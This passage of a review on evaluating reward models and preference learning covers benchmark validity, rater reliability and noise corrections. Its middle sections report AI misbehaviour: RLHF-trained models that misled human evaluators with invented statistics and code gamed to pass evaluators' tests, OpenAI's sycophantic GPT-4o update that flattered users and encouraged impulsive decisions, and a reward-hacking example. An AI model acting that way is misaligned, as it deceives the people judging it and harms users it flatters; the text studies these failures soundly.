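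The constructed conflicts may also be harder than real ones. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, value and feature go together in every earlier choice, but a real user's history would probably contain exceptions. A user who once chose a harm-avoiding assistant with few updates would have given the model evidence to separate the two. The flattering-phrase experiment is more realistic in this respect, because its correlation is strong but imperfect.

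Some correlates may never cause trouble. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a patient who always picks doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that has learned only to pick family doctors will serve this patient well until the patient needs a heart specialist. Researchers need to rule out this shortcut if they claim that the assistant has learned what the patient values, but not if they claim only that it can predict the patient's choice of family doctor.

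If a learned reward relies on length as a stand-in for quality, that reliance is less likely to be harmless once a policy is trained on the reward. Length may follow quality closely in answers that people write, but a policy rewarded for length can add words without adding anything useful.

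## Tests against human votes, task scores and deployed systems

Researchers can test whether such shortcuts matter in practice by training a policy on each reward model and checking the results outside the simulation. The true reward is unknown there, so they choose a criterion, such as public votes or scores on tasks with checkable answers, and see which measures of the reward model predict it.

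### Nine reward models and a public vote

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests in mathematics, coding and other subjects, each with 32 sampled answers that a program can check for correctness. Frick and colleagues computed 12 metrics in 12 domains.

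To see which metrics were useful, the researchers chose nine popular reward models that scored highly on RewardBench, an older benchmark. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, all written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. For each prompt, the researchers paired the top-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained copies and three unmodified language models, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

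The differences were modest. The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap at which the better model wins about 56 per cent of votes. Llama scored 1178 without any extra training, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The worst copy was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on human votes best predicted these results, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the public vote. Some other reasonable-looking metrics had almost no predictive value. One of them uses a reward model to rank the 20 language models that wrote the answers, then compares this ranking with the voters' ranking. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model behind the winning copy, agreed with only 67 per cent of individual votes, but its ranking of the language models had a correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking.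 A reward model can misjudge many pairs of answers and still rank language models well, because its errors average out over thousands of comparisons. The errors do not average out in DPO, which learns from the individual pairs.

PPE also includes a small regret test. It measures how often the reward model picks a wrong answer from a sample of 1 to 32 answers when a right one was available. This measure was a weaker predictor than accuracy on votes. Frick and colleagues suggest that it may matter less for DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, and more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

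Accuracy also had an advantage in this comparison because it and the outcome both came from votes on the same website. A shared taste for long, neatly formatted answers, for example, would raise both, which is a method effect in Campbell and Fiske's sense. This effect does not seem to explain most of the result. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the public vote for answer style, the correlations with the vote-based metrics fell only slightly, and the correlations with the metrics based on correct answers did not change.

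Frick and colleagues found that scoring each reward model by its worst categories of prompt, rather than by its average, raised the correlation with the public vote for nearly every metric. For accuracy, the correlation reached 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy in training can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the public vote, so language models trained with higher-scoring reward models tended to be less popular. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Frick and colleagues criticize such benchmarks for often using artificially flawed answers, which differ from the mistakes language models actually make. They selected the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Selecting them this way would weaken the correlation but not by itself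 make it negative.

All these correlations were calculated from nine reward models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, which covers nearly everything the simulations found. Removing one reward model can change a correlation a lot. Average accuracy on the tests with checkable answers correlates at about 0.6 with the public vote across all nine, but at only about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both. Testing many metrics also makes a high correlation by chance more likely. If somebody tried 20 unrelated and useless metrics on nine reward models, the best would have a correlation above 0.6 about half the time. Making the correlations more precise would require more reward models, because more votes would only make each language model's score more precise.

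### Where higher accuracy stops helping

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the older benchmark with a harder one and tested more reward models on it. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth part has questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores.

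The benchmark was a good predictor of reward models' performance in best-of-n sampling. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, and each of 113 reward models chose one answer per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did on the tasks. With so many reward models, chance is unlikely to explain the correlation, although Malik and colleagues had trained many of them from similar ingredients.

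They also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones got so many answers right that it hardly mattered which one a reward model picked, and doing well on one set of tasks no longer correlated with doing well on the others. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies when the available answers differ a lot in quality, and it may be much lower for a language model that is already good at the task.

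Malik and colleagues got different results when they used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Task score, best of 16 | Task score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts to PPO | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones of the same kind | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
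| Two built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Accuracy separated poor reward models from decent ones. Across the first two rows, its correlation with the result of PPO is about 0.88, almost entirely because of the three weak reward models, some of which learned from deliberately reversed preferences. Among the other nine, the correlation is about −0.26, but the policies are so similar that the sign means little.

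The last row is more surprising because the three reward models built on Llama gave poor results when used for training, even though they had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices among 16 answers. Training with the one with the highest benchmark score raised the language model's average from 54.1 to only 54.5, while training with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised it to 60.2. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also share a base model and differ only in their later training.

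Malik and colleagues did not establish why this mismatch is so damaging, but they found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, or from its relatives. Unlike best-of-n sampling, PPO can push the policy towards new answers, which a reward model built on an unrelated language model may judge badly. Razin and colleagues' proof that the best reward model depends on the policy also fits the result. But only three reward models showed the effect at its strongest, and two of these shared a recipe. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the KL penalty. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

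Consulting several benchmarks would not have helped. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, both parts of PPE and a fifth benchmark correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all five test whether a reward model can pick out the better answer, and the three very weak reward models raise every correlation. Without those three, the original RewardBench correlates at about −0.8 with PPO results; the correlation was also negative in the public vote. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suspect that developers had been tuning their reward models to the old version.

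Lineage cannot fully explain the public vote, because the third most popular of the nine copies of Llama was trained with a reward model built on InternLM2, an unrelated language model. The two experiments also differ in other ways. Frick and colleagues measured popularity and used DPO, in which the reward model judged only answers that Llama had already written. Malik and colleagues mainly measured correctness and used PPO. They also tried several training settings for each reward model and reported the best intermediate version of the policy, which would hide some of the differences between reward models. A developer who can do only one training run might see larger differences than the table shows.

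### Predicting what one person wants

Both benchmarks treat an answer as good or bad regardless of who asked. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that deliberately did not.

The highest accuracy of any reward model in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 per cent, achieved by Gemini-3-Flash. It may have had some advantage because it wrote the answers. Larger reward models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

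In the main test, however, the reward models saw the question and the answers but nothing about the person. Any accuracy above 50 per cent therefore had to come from what people generally like, as with the empathy scores that Cronbach and Meehl criticised. The answers gave some general clues, since human raters scored the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. Showing the reward models the person's earlier questions made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes.

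Ma and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts the quality of policies. They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a very small language model. Another language model judged whether the answers met each person's wishes. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark and the judged quality of the answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call the relationship strong, partly because two older personalised benchmarks had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14. But a random ordering of six reward models would produce a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The new benchmark also had an advantage over the older ones, because the policies answered its questions.

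Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by pointing out that each accuracy figure comes from roughly a thousand comparisons and is precise to about three percentage points. That makes each reward model's score fairly clear, but it gives little indication of whether a seventh model would follow the same pattern.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

All of these studies assume that the criterion is sound. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Wen and colleagues who flipped preference labels) compared human approval with correctness on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and a large set of tests determined whether the program worked.

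The researchers trained the language models with PPO on rewards that imitated human judgement. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

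The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs the model produced before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
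|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Human approval rose in all three setups, so a developer who used it as the criterion would have reported three successes, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first setup, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures that Xu reproduces. In the second, the evaluators did worse than chance after training.

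The trained model's outputs were harder to judge, and the evaluators had not become careless. Readers used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it sometimes supported them with invented statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58 per cent of the full set.

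The programming reward also shows how accuracy on human judgements can favour the wrong reward. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two easiest tests (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49), so a benchmark based on those verdicts would probably rank the superficial reward above the true one. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and the incorrect ones misled people far less often.

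Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF caused this behaviour. They found that the code cut the stories so short that nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When they ran the original code, the policy ended up answering with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

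Chandna and colleagues then repeated the first setup with complete stories, a newer language model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. The share of correct answers rose to more than 70 per cent instead of stagnating. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its correctness no longer fell while its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups. In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this error explained most of the effect.

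In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long text. They add that developers with limited computing power commonly cut inputs short.

The critique weakens the claim that standard training tends to produce misleading models, and the size of the effect in a well-built system is unknown. But it does not change the finding that people approved more of the outputs although hardly more were correct. Approval after a few minutes' inspection is therefore not a safe substitute for correctness on tasks this hard.

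### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that a production system trained on user feedback has learned to please people in ways that harm them. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

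OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the update passed its tests. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

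Three kinds of evidence were available before the launch:

- **Offline tests**, which included mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems.
- **User comparisons** also looked good. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. They seemed to like it.
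- **Expert testers** had doubts. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

As in the earlier example of voters who enjoy flattery, the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The ratings did not record whether an answer was still good for someone a week later, which Messick would call construct underrepresentation. The user comparisons had the same weakness as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting the problem that the reward had helped cause.

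OpenAI's account of its own mistake gives no figures for the tests or the ratings. It also reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so that reward's part in the result is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when user comparisons look good. The episode supports listening to expert testers, but it is a single case. OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out well, so the account doesn't show how well their unease predicts a bad release.

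## Studies of the human judgements that serve as the standard

Outside simulations, every metric depends on human judgements such as user ratings, public votes and expert verdicts. If someone would answer the same question differently next week, a system that fails to predict today's answer may still have learned that person's preferences well.

### Asking the same people twice

Few preference studies ask people to repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on their personal details. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

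Suppose everyone has a fixed preference on each pair and reports the wrong one with the same probability each time. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, so an error rate of 20 per cent would explain the observed agreement (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A perfect model of these people's preferences would then match only 80 per cent of their recorded choices. For strong preferences alone, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 85 per cent. The study's own reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of strong preferences, about 12 points below that ceiling.

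These ceilings are rough, because with 75 comparisons the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 57 to 79 per cent. Some people may also have changed their minds. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning was designed for fixed rewards, whereas human preferences change over time.

People repeat some other judgements more reliably. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, and no repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. Averages over many people can also be stable when individual answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves, and the preferences estimated from the two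 halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone else switches their choice. Fifty people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice in 91 per cent of these 200 trials. One participant praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet. The experiment shows that people remember their choices poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they had no preference, because they could no longer compare the two answers side by side and some of their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen.

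### Four kinds of response

A low rate of agreement shows that people change their answers, but not why. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of response. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart. The examples in the table are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same chatbot answer on different occasions.

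| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but has to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way, interpret with caution |
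| Measurement artefact | The task confused the person, or they did not read carefully | An answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be fully settled | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these apart by asking for the same judgement under conditions that should not change it. Repeating an item later can reveal non-attitudes, rewording it can reveal constructed preferences, and swapping the order of the items or answers can reveal careless responding. A further check is whether a person's answers to different items about the same value form a coherent position.

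A rater can pass all these checks and still give ratings that don't measure what the researcher intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

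### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how consistently people rate similar items in two datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer a request. They compared the scores that the same person gave to two similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. Of the 683 pairs in PRISM, 19.9 per cent were inconsistent, compared with 35.7 per cent of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

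Some of these gaps are not contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts in PRISM involved identical answers, so some of the other differences in score may be justified. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs compare requests that Ghafouri and colleagues consider unequally harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, the rater correctly gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 240 conflicts. The conflict rate also depends on which pairs count as similar, and was 54.9 per cent in a much wider pool of PRISM pairs.

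Forty-four of the PRISM conflicts involved the same prompt, the same answer and the same language model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how common each kind is among all responses. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, but this was almost guaranteed, because the coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

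The test of wording used seven pairs of requests from PluriHarms. Three pairs made essentially the same request in different words, and in 16.7 per cent of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for a way around a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. The share of gaps this large ranged from 5 per cent for the pair about Goldman Sachs executives to 24 per cent for the pair about the reactor, so three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate. In the other four pairs, one request was more harmful, and people rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 7.9 per cent of cases. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse.

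Finally, Ghafouri and colleagues examined how inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person by dividing the variance of their scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of their scores. Raters with below-average ratios scored requests 13.2 points higher for harm than the other raters did. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In a simulation in the appendix with five raters per prompt, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half.

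This ratio does not use repeated items, and it can penalise raters with good judgement. Suppose a theme contains a mild request and a severe one. A rater who scores them 20 and 90 will tend to get a higher ratio than one who scores both 95, even though the first rater may be more discerning. The filter could therefore select strict raters over careful ones, and that alone would raise the average harm score. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the verdict, but it does not show which verdict is better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way improves reward models.

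### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the strongest version of the standard view to be that these responses don't need new categories. On this view, the Bradley-Terry model can include a separate error rate for each rater and separate effects for each item, so the learner would automatically discount unreliable answers. They accept that such models are available, and that it can be reasonable to treat picking A in 75 per cent of contexts as a weak preference. But they argue that the four kinds of response need different remedies, and that a single noise model would blur them together. They add that inconsistency went with milder harm ratings, whereas under a standard noise model errors would fall evenly on both sides.

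The evidence about milder ratings is weak because it depends on the variance ratio. The argument about remedies is better, although it mostly supports collecting different data. A richer model can separate the effect of wording from the preference if raters see two wordings of the same request. But if each rater sees each item only once, no model can distinguish an absent preference from a weak one. Repeating items is fairly cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 500 repeat ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

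### What random errors do to accuracy

Suppose random slips reverse a share f of the labels in a test set. A reward model then gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

recorded accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − f) + (1 − true accuracy) × f.

If f is 25 per cent, a perfect reward model scores 75 per cent, and two models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent score 70 and 65 per cent. The gap between those two models is halved, so an evaluator needs roughly four times as many comparisons to detect it. Anyone who knows f can reverse the formula to recover the true accuracy, but the result is sensitive to small errors in f. A recorded 70 per cent means a true accuracy of 90 per cent if f is 25 per cent, but only 83 per cent if f is 20 per cent.

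Errors in the training labels can worsen some metrics without affecting others. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90 per cent of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2.2 when β is 1. If mistakes reverse a quarter of the recorded choices, the labels favour the preferred answer only 70 per cent of the time, and the learned gap shrinks to 0.85. With enough data, the ranking, accuracy and regret stay the same, but divergence and parameter error get worse.

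Wu found this pattern when training reward models on partly reversed labels. Reversing 10 per cent of them lowered the accuracy of the smaller reward model by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16 per cent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 per cent for a larger one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work indicating that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured.

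Real errors may matter more if they are concentrated in close comparisons, where people's choices are least consistent. Reversing the preferences in the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps removed nearly all of what Wu's reward models had learned, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. But this exaggerates the problem, because Wu reversed all the close pairs, and an unsure person would get about half of them right.

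None of these calculations works when the errors follow a rule. If everyone votes for the longer answer, and it is the worse one in a quarter of pairs, a reward model that counts words agrees with 100 per cent of the votes and the true reward agrees with 75 per cent. If the same people voted again a week later, they would vote the same way, so the votes would look perfectly reliable.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

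Random errors also weaken correlations, such as the one between reward models' accuracy and people's ratings of the policies they train. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904, which Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, explain. If each measurement is the true value plus an independent random error, the errors do not change how the two measures vary together, but they widen the spread of each. As a result,

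observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation. For example, if accuracy has a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the square root of their product is 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.30 is then corrected to 0.30/0.6, or 0.50.

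The formula also gives the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach with noisy ratings, which is the square root of their reliability. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates this ceiling for datasets in which some items are noisier than others. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of AI systems as judges of occupational tasks, human ratings averaged by occupation had a reliability of only 0.093, which puts the ceiling at about 0.30. The reliability estimate is very uncertain, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40.

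Spearman's correction becomes erratic when reliability is low, because it divides by a small, uncertain number. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network and got impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of 100 image classes. In a simulation from *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Li and Ni propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by a cautiously high estimate of them.

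Systematic errors are a more serious problem, because Spearman's correction can make a false correlation look stronger. Suppose two measures of answer quality are unrelated except that both score long answers higher. In each measure, true quality has a variance of 1, the shared length bias adds 0.5 and random noise adds 0.5. The observed correlation is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Repeating the measurements would reproduce the length bias, so each measure would appear to have a reliability of 1.5/2, or 0.75. Spearman's formula then raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. Saccenti and colleagues show that shared errors can also lower a correlation, so the direction of the mistake is not always predictable.

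### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Even when people answer carefully and consistently, a system can learn the wrong preferences if it is built on a wrong assumption about what they are judging. When people compare two short clips of a robot or vehicle, most methods assume that they prefer the clip in which the machine collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far the machine's behaviour departs from the best behaviour available.

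Suppose every step costs a delivery van 1 point, and the van is five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips collect −2, so a model based on collected reward predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues instead calculate

departure from the best = value of the starting position − (reward collected + value of the final position),

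where the value of a position is the most reward that the van can still get from there. (They call this quantity the clip's "regret", but it describes the behaviour in the clip, not the policy that a learner produces.) The departure is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for driving towards the destination and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for driving away. The Boltzmann formula then predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

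To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a similar delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Departure from the best predicted unseen choices better, with a log-loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for collected reward and 0.69 for guessing. The advantage is modest, since these correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the option that people chose. Departure from the best also led to near-optimal policies more often when training sets were small. With larger sets, both models always did well, but only after the researchers added clips chosen specifically to help the collected-reward model. Without those clips, that model's policies were worse than acting at random.

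The wrong choice model can distort every metric. In the van example, a learner that has the true reward but models people as judging by collected reward predicts an even split, so its accuracy is 50 per cent and its divergence is large, even though its policy would be perfect. Another learner might fit the same choices with a reward of 2 points for each step towards the destination and 0 for each step away. It predicts people's choices as well as possible, but its van can earn unlimited points by driving back and forth without delivering anything. Accuracy and divergence would rank this useless reward above the true one. In a simulation that generates choices from collected reward, parameter error and regret could look good for a learner that would fail with real people. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human judgements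 by departure from the best.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons always identify the best policies if people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best, but not always if they judge it by the reward collected, for instance when a task can end after different numbers of steps. However, their model requires people to recognise the best behaviour when they see it. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this presumes people understand everything that could happen in the task, and proposes a compromise in which they only need to understand what would happen under the policy they are evaluating. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get people to answer in the way that the learner assumes.

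The two models make the same prediction when both options start from the same point and finish the task, as with two complete answers to the same question. The difference between the models matters more when someone judges a conversation or a long piece of work partway through.

### When people disagree

People often want different things, and a reward model fitted to everyone's votes treats this disagreement as noise. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, the same gap as if every person slightly preferred A. But if 60 per cent strongly prefer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, the learned reward matches nobody's preferences, and a policy that always gives A leaves 40 per cent of people with an answer they dislike.

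Sometimes no single reward can reproduce the majority's choices. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any reward gets at least one of these majorities wrong, so its accuracy on the three people's choices is at most 56 per cent. A model that predicts each comparison separately can reach 67 per cent.

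One person's priorities can also conflict, as in the simulations described earlier. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley-Terry and similar models correspond to the special case where such conflicts don't affect people's answers, apart from random variation.

How strongly people prefer an answer is a poor guide to whether others will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people judge each pair of answers. A further rater chose the answer the other raters preferred only 3.65 percentage points more often when their preference was strong than when it was weak.

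Whether a system should predict one right answer or the whole distribution of raters' judgements depends on why the raters disagree. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) draws this distinction for its own method. If raters make random errors about a fact, the target is still the fact, and the errors only make the estimate less precise. If no single correct label exists, as in judging whether a comment is toxic, the target is the distribution of judgements. One practical test is whether raters would agree given more time and information. They might never agree about whether a joke is offensive, but they probably would about whether a program works, and a system that accurately predicted their mistakes about the program would be of little use.

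Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks higher, so it cannot show whether the model has learned how people's judgements are distributed. If 60 per cent of people find a joke offensive, a model that predicts 60 per cent and one that predicts 95 per cent have the same accuracy, but their log-losses are 0.67 and 1.23.

Measuring the distribution of raters' answers takes more raters than most datasets have. If people are truly split 60 to 40 on an item, the majority of five random raters will give the minority's answer 32 per cent of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also warns against using the same raters to estimate the highest possible accuracy and to test a model, because the ceiling would then partly reflect those raters' random errors. It uses half of each item's raters for the ceiling and the other half for the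 test. In this method, a model score clearly above the ceiling counts as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

A system can also predict the distribution of answers well without learning anything about what people value. If one wording of a reactor request alarms people more than another, an accurate model will reproduce that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether the answers are preferences before deciding how to represent disagreement among the answers.

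## Which metric supports which claim

The evidence a developer needs when scoring a reward model or a policy depends on what they want to claim from the score. Kane's method requires evidence for each step from the score to the conclusion, and Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between kinds of claim, which helps identify the steps that need the most evidence. A claim about what the test measures, such as accuracy on more comparisons of the same kind, mainly needs evidence that the test covers the right material and that the result carries over to where the system will be used. A claim about a different outcome also needs evidence that the score predicts that outcome, and a claim about a construct needs evidence against other explanations of the score.

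Applied to seven claims about preference learning, this gives the following table.

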